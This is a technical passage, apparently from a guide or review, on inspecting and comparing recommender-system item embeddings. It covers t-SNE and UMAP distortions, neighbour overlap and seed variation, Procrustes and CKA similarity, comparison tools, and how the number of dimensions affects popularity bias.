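A common way to inspect the vectors is to plot them as points on a plane. *Understanding recommendation quality using embeddings* (Reusens, Haegemans and colleagues, 2017) mapped the users of a job recommender by their content features, so that business staff could see which kinds of users it served badly. But no two-dimensional plot can preserve all the distances between vectors with 50 or more dimensions, and the three usual plotting methods distort them differently.

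Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and plots each item's position along these two. Distances on the plot can be smaller than in the model but never larger, so two films that coincide on the plot may be far apart in the model. If the two directions account for 20% of the variation, the plot omits the other 80%, and groups that are separate in the model can overlap. PCA is therefore a poor tool for finding groups, though *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers often use it for that.

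The second method, t-SNE, tries to keep near neighbours together:

1. For each item i, it gives every other item a weight of exp(−d²/2σᵢ²), where d is the distance between them, and divides by the total so that the weights add up to one. It chooses σᵢ so that the weight is spread over roughly the number of neighbours specified by a setting called perplexity, typically between 5 and 50.
2. For each pair, it averages the two items' weights for each other.
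3. It computes similar weights for points on the plane, using 1/(1 + d²), and moves the points until the two sets of weights match as closely as it can make them.

Because each item has its own σ, t-SNE expands dense groups and contracts sparse ones. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) mapped two groups, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the two looked about the same size. Distances between groups can mislead too. In a test with three groups of 50 points, one pair of groups was five times as far apart as another. The map showed this difference at a perplexity of 50, but at lower values the groups looked equidistant. With 200 points per group, none of the perplexities they tried showed the difference.

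The strength of the grouping in a t-SNE map is also unreliable. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses the fact that adding a constant to every squared distance does not change the map. The constant multiplies each weight and the total by the same factor, exp(−constant/2σᵢ²), which cancels when the weight is divided by the total. Suppose film A is at distance 1 from one film and 2 from another, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to each makes the distances about 10.05 and 10.20, so the second film is now only 1.5% farther away than the first, instead of twice as far. If every other squared distance also increases by 100, t-SNE can draw exactly the same map.

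Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with measurements of 2,638 cells. They built a second dataset that had almost no separation between groups but produced a practically indistinguishable map. Each point's neighbours were in the same order in both datasets, so the map was still a good guide to which points were near each other. They also showed that when all distances are nearly equal, as they often are in high-dimensional data, changing them by 1% can produce a completely different map. Adding a single point in the middle of such a dataset could make two real groups disappear from the map.

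UMAP, the third method, links each item to its nearest neighbours (15 by default in a widely used implementation) and arranges the points so that linked items are close together. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on which methods suit which tasks. They judge t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, groups and outliers, and PCA better for comparing distances and densities. Of the 136 papers they examined, 44% gave no reason for their choice of method.

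A film that stands apart on a t-SNE map may well be unusual, but other unusual films may appear among ordinary ones. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot place one point extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside a group.

Repeating a projection usually reveals its artefacts. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* describes two UMAP runs with the same settings, only one of which placed a class of points in the middle of another class. An inspector who sees islands of films can also run the same projection on random vectors of the same size and check whether islands appear there too. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE on 500 random points in 100 dimensions, and at a perplexity of 2 the map seemed to show dramatic clusters.

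The most direct way to check a map is to compare it with the original vectors. If two films touch on the map, each should rank high on the other's list of nearest neighbours. This check catches only errors introduced by the projection. All three methods start from the item vectors, so if those vectors have an arbitrary scale, a map can reproduce them faithfully and still be arbitrary.

### Testing neighbour lists with people and tags

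Lists and maps leave the judgement to whoever looks at them. Pires and Almeida (2025), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tried four ways to evaluate item vectors, two that rely on human judges and two that use metadata. They trained five models on interactions alone:

- ALS and BPR are forms of matrix factorisation.
- Item2Vec adapts a method for learning word vectors, treating items that the same user chose like words that occur together.
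- User2Vec, a related method, learns vectors for users as well.
- RecVAE is a deep network that compresses a user's history and predicts items from the result.

The researchers chose each model's settings for recommendation accuracy. With these settings, RecVAE had the highest NDCG@15 on nine of ten datasets, and User2Vec had the lowest on nine. Five of the datasets had metadata for the other tests.

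Similarity tables, the most common form of inspection, show each model's nearest neighbours for an item side by side. On data from the music service Last.FM, BPR's neighbours for the Beatles were the Beach Boys, John Lennon and Ringo Starr, while RecVAE's were Interpol, the Killers and Muse. Those two lists seem easy to judge, but the lists for Shakira are harder. ALS's neighbours for her were three Latin pop singers, Juanes, Fanny Lu and Thalía, while Item2Vec's were three global pop stars, Rihanna, Beyoncé and Britney Spears. Which list is better depends on what the reader thinks is important about Shakira.

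Films raise the same difficulty. Item2Vec's neighbours for *Titanic* were *Good Will Hunting*, *Men in Black* and *Saving Private Ryan*. They look like poor matches by genre, but all four films came out in 1997 or 1998, so the model may have grouped them by era.

Intruder detection turns this judgement into a score. The researchers took an item and two of its near neighbours, added a random item, shuffled the four, and asked people to find the one that did not belong. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Ten people took part, giving 30 answers per model on each of three datasets. They found 90% of the intruders in User2Vec's sets of anime titles, compared with 63% for BPR, 60% for Item2Vec and 43% for ALS. On films from MovieLens, they found the most intruders in BPR's sets, at 67%, and only 33% in ALS's, not far above guessing.

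With 30 answers, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so only the larger gaps are meaningful. Ten of the 15 starting items in each dataset were popular and five were random. User2Vec's perfect score on random anime titles therefore comes from just 12 answers. The participants were mostly young adults and said they sometimes guessed. RecVAE is missing from this test because the researchers added it later, when the participants were no longer available.

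For attribute prediction, they gave each item the tags or categories that at least half of its nearest neighbours had, and compared these with its real ones. They report F1, which combines the share of predicted attributes that are correct with the share of real attributes found, and equals 1 only if both are perfect. The fourth test ranks all other items by how similar their tags are to a given item's, and checks how closely the ranking by vectors agrees. The results for Last.FM were:

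| Model | Recommendation accuracy (NDCG@15) | Intruders found | Attribute prediction (F1, 10 neighbours) | Agreement with tag ranking (NDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 0.186 | 67% | 0.465 | 0.436 |
| BPR | 0.160 | 90% | 0.375 | 0.385 |
| Item2Vec | 0.189 | 87% | 0.405 | 0.414 |
| User2Vec | 0.023 | 67% | 0.458 | 0.423 |
| RecVAE | 0.205 | – | 0.156 | 0.243 |

RecVAE recommended artists about nine times as accurately as User2Vec, but User2Vec's neighbours predicted an artist's tags about three times as well as RecVAE's. User2Vec also predicted the attributes of products from the retailer BestBuy best, scoring 0.336 against RecVAE's 0.083. A model that recommends poorly can therefore have neighbours that predict attributes well, but this doesn't always happen. On MovieLens, User2Vec scored 0.408, which was ahead of RecVAE's 0.300 but well behind BPR's 0.516.

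The tests also rank the models differently. ALS was best at predicting Last.FM tags but tied for last in intruder detection. Even within one test, the ranking depends on the measure. On the anime data, Item2Vec had the highest rank correlation with the tag ranking over the whole catalogue (0.280) but the smallest overlap among the top ten neighbours.

Pires and Almeida prefer the two tests based on metadata because they cover every item and involve no personal opinion. The tests are therefore repeatable, but they are only as good as the tags. Based on Last.FM tags, the artist nearest to Elvis Presley is Madonna, partly because both are tagged "metal". The artist nearest to the Beatles is Muse, which was one of RecVAE's apparent mistakes in the similarity table. MovieLens has only 20 genres, so many films tie as nearest to any given film, and the researchers broke ties at random when they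 compared top-ten lists. The overlap was close to zero for all five models, so this comparison is little use for judging any of them.

Another problem with this comparison is that the tests measure closeness by cosine. Item2Vec and User2Vec are trained in a similar way to word vectors, and different sets of word vectors can give the same scores but different cosines. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, suggest that one set of word vectors may beat another largely because of which of its equivalent solutions training happened to return. Pires and Almeida give one value per model and dataset, without repeated training runs, so their tables cannot rule this out. The tables do show that recommendation accuracy is a poor guide to whether an item's neighbours by cosine share its tags. But RecVAE may have learned a good deal about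 music that the cosines between its item vectors do not reflect.

### Distances and listening habits

Even if an item's neighbours are sensible, the distances to them may not mean anything. Shakespeare and Roth (2024), in *Interpreting Node Embedding Distances Through n-order Proximity Neighbourhoods*, investigated this with data from the music service Deezer. They built one network of 5,950 artists from playlists and another of 2,681 from listening sessions. The weight of a link between two artists is based on how much more often they appear together than chance would predict. A pair that appears together four times as often as predicted has a weight of log₂ 4 = 2.

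Two artists can be close in such a network for different reasons. They may appear together, or they may appear alongside the same other artists without ever meeting, much as "big" and "large" occur in similar sentences. The researchers looked at both relations, and at a more remote one that applies the second idea twice. For each relation they sorted pairs of artists into four classes by strength, and used unrelated pairs as a control. If distances are interpretable, these five classes should occupy distinct ranges. The score is the average difference between the classes, so higher is better:

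| Relation | SVD, sessions | DeepWalk, sessions | SVD, playlists | DeepWalk, playlists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appear together | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Appear with the same artists | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| More remote | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

SVD, the matrix factorisation method, had the highest score of the five methods in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the remote relation on playlists, where a neural network called SDNE scored highest, at 0.70. DeepWalk learns from random walks through the network as if they were sentences. It and a similar method, node2vec, did not consistently place related artists closer than unrelated ones, even though Shakespeare and Roth had chosen the settings of both methods to maximise this score.

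The score would also be high if weakly linked artists lay closer together than strongly linked ones. The paper includes a separate measure that would detect this, and SVD kept related artists closest on that measure too. The researchers multiplied each SVD dimension by its singular value, which reflects how much of the data the dimension accounts for, and other scalings would have given different cosines. They tested only cosine distance, and on only one service, so the ranking of methods may not hold for films or products.

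An inspector can run a simpler version of this check on any recommender by comparing the ranges of distances in three groups of item pairs: those that many users chose together, those that a few did and those that nobody did. If the ranges overlap heavily, a list of neighbours may still be useful, but there is no basis for saying that one film is twice as far from *Titanic* as another.

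## Changing a setting and comparing the two models' vectors

If a developer doubles the number of dimensions and retrains a recommender, many items will have new nearest neighbours. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because retraining with the old setting and a new seed also changes items' neighbours. To find out what effect the setting had, the developer has to train several models with each setting and check whether models with different settings differ more than models with the same setting.

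### Retraining, further training and editing

Retraining with a new setting starts from new random vectors. Rotating all the user and item vectors together gives an equally good solution, so the new coordinates may not match the old ones, and subtracting an item's old vector from its new one is pointless. Any difference between the two models combines the effect of the setting with random variation between the two training runs.

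A service may instead keep its model and continue training it on new data, perhaps every night. The old and new coordinates correspond at first, so the distance an item has moved is meaningful after a short update. But the extra training may have moved the item as well as the new data. To separate the two effects, the developer can train a copy of the old model for the same number of steps on a fresh sample of old data. *Continued Pretraining of FinBERT on Finnish Histopathological Reports* (2026) measures this kind of change in a language model by running the same held-out texts through it before and after the extra training, taking vectors from 13 points in the network, and comparing the two sets at each point. An inspector can do the same with a sequence recommender by running the same saved histories through both versions.

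A developer might edit parameters directly, without retraining, by rounding the stored numbers to save memory or setting one coordinate to zero for every item. These edits are deterministic, so one comparison is enough to measure their effect. In matrix factorisation, an edit to film A's vector changes only the scores and similarities that involve A. In SASRec, it also changes the user vector of everyone with A in their recent history, which changes their scores for other films. A random edit of the same size is a useful control, because any change of that size may have much the same effect.

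### Setting up the comparison

For a retrained model, the procedure is:

1. Fix the data, the split into training and test records, and the set of items to compare.
2. Change one setting and leave the others alone. If the developer retunes everything else to suit the new value, the comparison is between two packages of settings. The developer should also decide in advance whether both versions train for the same time or each stops when its held-out accuracy levels off.
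3. Train several seeds of each version. Using the same seed for both versions does not cancel the randomness, because a model with 100 dimensions uses the random numbers differently from one with 50.
4. Take the vectors from the same place in each model, and use the same similarity measure and number of neighbours throughout. User vectors also need the same histories.
5. Compare every pair of models, keeping pairs with the same setting apart from pairs with different settings.
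6. Record each model's accuracy, since a version that has barely learned anything will have different vectors for that reason alone.

The item set matters because an item's neighbours depend on which other items are available. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (Treny Ortega, 2026) compared ten language models that turn a scientific paper's title and abstract into a vector. When the search covered only papers from the same discipline and five-year period, two models shared 30% of a paper's 25 nearest neighbours on average. When it covered 400,000 papers from all disciplines and periods, they shared 17.5%.

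Five seeds of each version give 10 pairs with the old setting, 10 with the new one and 25 with different settings. Each model appears in nine of these 45 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. A permutation test accounts for this by dividing the ten models into two groups of five in every possible way and counting how many divisions produce a gap at least as large as the real one. There are 126 divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. With three seeds of each version there are only ten divisions, so even a perfect separation gives a p-value of 0.1.

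### Neighbour overlap and Jaccard similarity

The simplest measure takes an item's k nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear in both lists. If s neighbours are in both, the neighbour overlap is s/k. Jaccard similarity divides s by the number of different items in the two lists together:

J = s / (2k − s)

Suppose k is five. Two models with different settings share two of a film's neighbours, so their lists contain eight different films and J = 2/8 = 0.25. Two models with the same setting but different seeds share four, so J = 4/6 = 0.67. If other pairs of runs give similar figures, changing the setting altered the film's neighbours more than changing the seed did.

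For another film, the result might look like this:

| Pairs of models | Neighbours shared | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two seeds, old setting | 3 | 0.43 |
| Two seeds, new setting | 4 | 0.67 |
| Different settings, four pairs | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.43, 0.67 |

The average is 0.55 for pairs with the same setting and 0.49 for pairs with different settings. But every value in the last row also occurs between models that differ only in seed, so the inspector can't conclude anything about this film. The setting may have no effect on it, or an effect too small to detect with two seeds.

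The two versions can also differ in stability. If agreement between seeds is 0.8 with the old setting and 0.5 with the new one, agreement of 0.6 between settings may only mean that the new setting makes training noisier. A figure below both 0.8 and 0.5 would be evidence that the setting moved an item in a consistent direction.

Jaccard similarity can also compare the sets of users that different versions of a recommender serve well, as Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did in *User-Adaptive Fusion of Multiple Foundation Models for Recommender Systems*. They built versions with four different encoders, which are pretrained models that turn an item's title or image into a vector. For each version, they listed the users whose next purchase was among its top 30 recommendations. Pairs of lists from different encoders had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.48 in a graph-based recommender and 0.46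 in SASRec. When they kept the encoder and changed only the seed, the similarity was around 0.8, so chance explains some but not all of the difference between encoders.

*Decision4Rec* (2026) describes a less conclusive comparison, based on accuracy, between two versions of its recommender that use language models with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Retraining the smaller version with two more seeds changed NDCG@10 by up to 3%. The larger version was better by 5 and 8 points on two datasets, more than the change of seed could explain, but by only 0 and 1 point on two others. The researchers trained the larger version only once, so how much its results vary between seeds is unknown.

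Comparing neighbour lists can also overstate or miss changes. If fifty films are almost equally close to a given film, a tiny movement can replace its whole top five. If a tight group of films moves together to a different part of the space, each film will keep its neighbours. A neighbour that slips from fifth place to sixth also counts the same as one that falls to four-thousandth. Repeating the comparison with 10, 50 and 100 neighbours detects some of these cases.

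### How much neighbours vary between seeds

Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021), in *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, measured the baseline for matrix factorisation. They trained each model ten times on the same data with the same settings and changed only the random starting vectors. They then compared the ten nearest neighbours in the first run, by cosine similarity, with those in the other nine. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity for BPR and for probabilistic matrix factorisation (PMF), along with the share of the user-item table that is filled:

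| Dataset | Share filled | Items, BPR | Items, PMF | Users, BPR | Users, PMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M (films) | 2.51% | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Last.FM (artists) | 0.81% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Pinterest (images) | 0.16% | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| CiteULike (papers) | 0.14% | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| BookCrossing (books) | 0.06% | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

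On Pinterest data, changing the seed alone can reduce the Jaccard similarity between two BPR models to 0.45, so the same similarity after changing a setting doesn't show that the setting had a large effect. On MovieLens, 0.45 would be well below the baseline of 0.70. The researchers kept the training examples in the same order in every run. A new seed ordinarily changes the order too, so the usual variation may be larger.

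The recommendations also varied between seeds. For BPR, the average Jaccard similarity between top-ten lists was 0.78 on MovieLens and 0.28 on BookCrossing. Two top-ten lists that share five items have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33, so more than half the items change only when the value is below 0.33. Five of the 15 results from Gabbolini and colleagues are below that. They overstate the problem by setting the threshold at 0.5, where two lists still share between six and seven items.

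The vectors of popular items were much more stable than those of rare items, which depend more on their random starting points. The researchers plot this for Last.FM and report very similar results for the other datasets. An average over the whole catalogue is therefore a poor baseline for a particular item. A better baseline is the item's own variation between seeds, or at least that of items of similar popularity.

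Gabbolini and colleagues also found a way to reduce the variation. In their variant of matrix factorisation, an item's vector includes a weighted sum of the vectors of similar items, with the weights computed from the interaction table before training. For BPR on MovieLens items, the similarity between seeds rose from 0.70 to 0.93. The weights are the same in every run, which must explain part of the improvement. With less variation between seeds, smaller effects of a setting would be easier to detect, but the findings would apply to the variant, not to ordinary BPR.

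Another check is to compare a model with itself. *From Benchmarks to the Bench* ranked molecules twice with one model, breaking ties at random each time, and the two top tens shared 9.94 molecules on average. Ties therefore explained almost none of the disagreement between seeds.

### Orthogonal Procrustes alignment

Neighbour lists are local, so an inspector also needs a measure of whether the overall arrangement of items has changed. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment rotates one model's item vectors, all together, until they are as close as possible to the other model's vectors, and then measures the remaining gap. *Geometric Stability* (2026) sets out the calculation:

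1. Put the item vectors of the two models in tables X and Y, with one row per item in the same order. Subtract the average row of each table from all its rows, so that both sets of points have their centre at zero.
2. Divide each table by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that both have the same overall size.
3. Compute YᵀX, a small table with a row and a column for each dimension, and split it into UΣVᵀ by singular value decomposition. U and V are rotations (possibly with a reflection), and Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly the two models vary together along each matched pair of directions.
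4. Rotate Y by R = UVᵀ, the best possible rotation.
5. Compute the similarity, where ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared entries:

1 − ‖X − YR‖² / (‖X‖² + ‖YR‖²)

Because both tables have size one, the result equals the sum of the singular values. It is 1 if the two sets of points match exactly after rotation.

In the running example, rotating films A, B and C by a quarter turn gives a similarity of exactly 1. Multiplying the item coordinates by (1/2, 2) gives singular values of 1/14 and 12/14, so the similarity is 13/14, or about 0.93. That seems high, given that film A's nearest neighbour by cosine changed from C to B.

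Procrustes similarity can also be too high when there are few items. With 50 dimensions and 60 items, a rotation can bring even unrelated points fairly close together. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) guards against this with five-fold cross-validation. It splits the data into five parts, fits the rotation on four, measures the similarity on the fifth, and averages the results over all five choices of the held-out part. If the two models have different numbers of dimensions, the inspector can add zeros to the shorter vectors.

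After the rotation, the inspector can also measure how far each item moved. But a few items with very long vectors can largely determine the rotation, and many ordinary items may then seem to have moved only because the rotation aligns them poorly.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids rotation by comparing relations between items. For each model, the inspector subtracts the average vector and computes the dot product of every pair of items. This gives two square tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers:

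CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / (√(Σ K_ij²) × √(Σ L_ij²))

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced the measure, in part to find out whether networks with different random starting points learn similar representations. The measure can compare models with different numbers of dimensions. For the three rescaled films it gives 0.96, which again doesn't show that A has a new nearest neighbour.

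CKA gives even more weight to strong directions than Procrustes alignment does. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), Procrustes similarity depends on the sum of the singular values and CKA on the sum of their squares. Suppose that 90% of the variation in the item vectors lies along one direction that both models share. The other 10% is spread evenly over nine directions in which the models have nothing in common. Procrustes similarity is then about 0.90, but CKA is

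0.9² / (0.9² + 9 × (0.1/9)²) ≈ 0.999

If the shared direction were popularity, two models with little else in common would look almost identical, even though items of similar popularity could have completely different neighbours in the two models.

CKA is also too high when there are few items, a bias that *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses. Treny Ortega used a corrected version and still found a wide gap between CKA and neighbour overlap. For the average positions of 26 disciplines, the typical CKA between two models was 0.94. For individual papers within a discipline, it was about 0.63, and the models shared only about eight of a paper's 25 neighbours. Values such as 0.63 are hard to interpret without a baseline, because sorting the papers into random groups and comparing the group averages also gave a CKA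 of 0.63.

However, CKA and neighbour overlap largely agreed on which pairs of models were most alike, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so either would have been adequate for ranking the pairs. Of the two, only neighbour overlap measures how much a reader's list of related papers depends on the model. Treny Ortega's models differ in design and training data, so two versions of one recommender will often differ less.

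| Measure | Not affected by | Misleading when |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap or Jaccard similarity, by cosine | Rotation, overall scale, length of individual vectors | Many items are almost equally close, or a whole group moves together |
| Procrustes similarity | Rotation, overall scale, moving all items by the same amount | There are few items per dimension, or a few long vectors dominate |
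| CKA | Rotation, overall scale, moving all items by the same amount | There are few items, or one strong direction dominates |

Stretching a single coordinate affects all three measures, so if training doesn't fix the scale of each dimension, the inspector should compare items by their scores instead. Cosine neighbours also change if the inspector adds the same vector to every item, so subtracting the average item vector in one model but not the other would create a spurious difference.

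No single measure of this kind captures every aspect of similarity, according to a survey, a benchmark and a systematic evaluation cited in *TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026). For a recommender, neighbour overlap is the natural starting point because its result refers to particular items. Procrustes similarity or CKA can then indicate whether the overall arrangement of the vectors has also changed.

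### How people choose items to compare

A catalogue may have 100,000 items, so the inspector has to decide which ones to examine. Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2019) built the tool described in *Embedding Comparator* to address this problem. They interviewed 13 people who worked with embeddings in fields such as machine translation, computational biology and literary studies. Eleven compared the nearest neighbours of particular objects, and many were uneasy about how they chose those objects. People who studied data tended to choose familiar objects, such as words with a known change of meaning, and worried that they would never find anything unexpected. People who built models chose objects that were difficult, fitted a hypothesis or were random, and feared that other researchers would accuse them of cherry-picking.

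They also distrusted the usual methods for viewing a whole embedding at once. One had given up t-SNE because its settings and random start made it too easy to get a pleasing picture: "You can tease apart whatever you want from t-SNE." Another had used Procrustes alignment to compare embeddings, but it gave the expected result only some of the time, and they could not tell whether the results reflected the embeddings or the method. The singular value decomposition used in Procrustes alignment gives the same answer every time for the same vectors, so the instability probably came from the vectors or from the choice of objects to align.

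For *Emblaze*, Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022) interviewed nine more specialists and heard similar complaints. One called the available methods for comparing embeddings "very rudimentary". Another wanted to find the points that moved the most. Some with large datasets had mostly stopped looking at individual neighbours, because it took too long unless they already knew which points were interesting. Neither set of interviews is a survey of recommender developers, but choosing examples is as difficult for films as for words.

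### Ranking items by how much they changed

The Embedding Comparator chooses the items automatically. It computes the Jaccard similarity between each item's nearest neighbours in one model and those in the other (50 neighbours by default), then sorts the whole catalogue by similarity. The opening screen lists the items that changed most beside those that changed least. For each item, it shows which neighbours the two models share and which appear in only one. A histogram shows how the similarities are distributed, so an analyst can see whether the items at the top of the list are unusual.

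Fifteen people tried the tool in the evaluation. They compared word vectors trained on English books from 1800–1810 with vectors trained on books from 1990–2000, spending half the session with the tool and half writing code in a notebook. The researchers gave them starter code for the notebook and varied which half came first. The averages were:

| | Embedding Comparator | Notebook |
|---|---|---|
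| Time to first insight | 1 min 16 s | 8 min 13 s |
| Insights | 10.7 | 4.1 |
| Theories about a cause | 1.7 | 0.3 |

In the notebook, nine people looked up words they already expected to differ. With the tool, they came across words such as "aids", which used to mean "helps". This is good evidence that a sorted list gets people started faster than a blank notebook. However, the study counted an insight whenever a participant described a similarity or difference as meaningful, and did not measure how many insights were correct. It also did not test whether the same words would top the list after retraining with another seed.

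For a recommender this is a serious gap, because rare items change most between seeds and will tend to fill the top of the list. Two films illustrate the problem, again with five neighbours:

| | Jaccard, different settings | Jaccard, different seeds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known film | 2/8 = 0.25 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Rare film | 1/9 = 0.11 | 1/9 = 0.11 | 0 |

Sorting by the first column of figures puts the rare film on top, even though the setting affected it no more than a new seed would have, while sorting by the last column puts the well-known film on top. Some of the largest differences among 100,000 items will still be flukes, so the inspector should train each version with a few more seeds and check whether the top items stay near the top.

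Heimerl, Kralj and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern with a different tool, *embComp*. They compared two embeddings of 5,402 authors linked by joint publications. The authors who kept at most two of their 15 neighbours had very few publications. As well as overlap, embComp reports spread, which is the rank in the second model of whichever of an item's first-model neighbours is now farthest from it. This separates neighbours that only just dropped off the list from those that ended up far away. The tool also compares how distant the neighbours are and how crowded each item's surroundings are.

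Emblaze looks for groups of items that changed in the same way. For each item it notes which neighbours are new in the second model and which have gone. The distance between two items x and y is then

½ [J(gained by x, gained by y) + J(lost by x, lost by y)]

where J here is the Jaccard distance, one minus the Jaccard similarity. Two films that both lost the same westerns and gained the same comedies have a distance of 0. Emblaze forms groups of items with small distances. It ranks a group higher if its members gained and lost similar neighbours, if the relations inside the group changed, and if the members have many neighbours in common. The ranking also depends on what the user is currently looking at. A change that many items share is easier to interpret than a list of single items, though a group can also form by chance, so the inspector should run the same search on two seeds.

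Sivaraman and colleagues tested Emblaze with three specialists, who each brought their own data. Only one compared different trained models, which were four versions of a language model that represented 5,000 concepts. The original version placed phrases such as "blue umbrella" among the colour words, and further training on facts about the concepts corrected this. The other two specialists compared different two-dimensional maps of the same data. All three liked the suggested groups but were initially confused by the coloured stripes that summarised the changes. The researchers say that this was not a comprehensive evaluation. They did not compare Emblaze with another tool or count correct or incorrect findings.

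### Newer methods and the place of the older tools

Yan and colleagues still discuss the Embedding Comparator, Emblaze and embComp in their 2026 review of comparison tools. They mainly criticize such tools for relying on distances between individual points and revealing little about the overall shape of the data. Their own tool, TopoAlign, groups items into overlapping clusters, links clusters that share members, and draws the resulting networks for two models with matching parts in similar positions. A user can see whether a cluster in one model has split or merged in the other. The evidence for its usefulness again consists of case studies and expert comments.

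*LatentFlow* (2026) tracks how molecules move between clusters across a network's layers and across different states of a model. Most earlier tools examine one embedding or compare two. A service that updates its recommender every night could use a similar display to track how films move between clusters over a month.

Two methods find differences without a map. In *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025) compute a table of similarities between all items for each model and subtract one table from the other. The leading eigenvectors of the result, which are its strongest patterns, identify groups of items that one model clusters together and the other does not. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) describes a related method, RDX, which finds pairs of items that are close in one model and far apart in the other,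 then sorts them into groups. Both methods use more than a fixed number of neighbours, so they can detect a tight group of films moving together, which the Jaccard ranking misses.

General-purpose viewers still lack proper support for comparing embeddings. *Embedding Atlas* (2025), which presents an open-source tool for exploring large embeddings, lists this as future work. For now, users can label each point with its version and filter or colour by that label, but they cannot see two versions side by side.

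The older tools remain fairly useful because their central calculation is simple. An inspector can reproduce the Embedding Comparator's ranking in a few lines of code and add the comparison between seeds that the tool lacks. Emblaze accepts more than two embeddings at once, and Sivaraman and colleagues list random variation between training runs among the things it can compare, so a user can load several seeds of each version together. With RDX or the method of Jalali and colleagues, an inspector can do the equivalent check by running the method on two seeds of the same version. If the resulting groups are as large and as easy to name as those from two settings, the inspector has no reason to attribute either quality to the change in setting.

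## What common settings do to users and items

Changing the number of dimensions, the regularisation or the choice of negative examples often affects how a recommender treats popular items, sometimes with almost no change in accuracy. Most of the evidence comes from matrix factorisation on public datasets, although several studies from 2026 look for similar effects in larger models.

### Number of dimensions

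A model with one dimension gives each user and each item a single number. Every user with a positive number gets the same ranking of items, and every user with a negative number gets the reverse. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023) points out that one of these rankings orders the items by popularity.

More dimensions allow more rankings, but not all of them. Suppose we add a film D, with vector (1, 1), to the running example. D lies halfway between B = (1, 2) and C = (1, 0), so its score for any user is the average of theirs. D therefore can't be any user's clear favourite. But if we added a third dimension, with D at (1, 1, 1) and the other films' third coordinate set to 0, a user with vector (1, 1, 5) would rank D first, with a score of 7 against 3 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C.

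Ohsaka and Togashi count the rankings a model can produce. In two dimensions, the user vectors that score two given films equally form a line through the origin, and users on opposite sides of it prefer different films. Four films make six pairs, and six such lines cut the plane into at most 12 regions, each with its own ranking. A two-dimensional model can therefore produce at most 12 of the 24 possible rankings, while a three-dimensional one can produce all 24. For n items and d dimensions, the number of different top-K lists is at most n raised to the smaller of K and 2d.

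For top-50 lists and 64 dimensions, this limit is n⁵⁰, which is more than the number of top-50 lists that exist. If a 64-dimensional model recommends a narrow range of items, the counting argument alone doesn't explain it.

The paper also shows that a few popular films can make every film that resembles them outrank niche ones. Suppose all users prefer films A and B to C, as u and v do. A film halfway between A and B then outranks C for everyone, because its score is the average of A's and B's. The same is true of any film in a cone of vectors around the popular films, and the cone grows as popular or unpopular items are added to the catalogue. Real users don't all prefer the popular films, so in practice this is only a tendency.

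In tests of a widely used form of matrix factorisation on films, songs and product reviews, models with few dimensions recommended much more popular items than models with many. On songs, adding dimensions improved accuracy and shifted recommendations towards less popular songs. On films, accuracy levelled off at 1,024 dimensions, while recommendations were least skewed towards popular films at 512. Some pairs of models found almost the same share of held-out items but differed substantially in how much of the catalogue they recommended. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reasonably choose the smaller, cheaper model.

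They also simulated repeated retraining. The first model was trained on half of each user's records and recommended 50 items. They added any of these that appeared in the hidden half to the training data for the next model. On films, models with 128 and 256 dimensions did worse than one with 64 in the first round, but better afterwards. An ordinary offline test covers only the first round. On songs, the 64-dimensional model continued to gather data about users, but the data covered only a small proportion of the songs.

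The mathematics applies to any model that ranks by dot product, including two-tower models. The measurements come from one training method and three public datasets, so a service would have to test how many dimensions it needs.

### Dimensional collapse

A model with 64 dimensions may use only a few of them. Researchers call this dimensional collapse and often measure it by stable rank:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

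The σ values are the singular values of the table of vectors, ordered from largest to smallest, and measure how much of the table lies along each direction. The stable rank is 64 if all 64 values are equal, and 2 if σ₁² equals the sum of the other squares.

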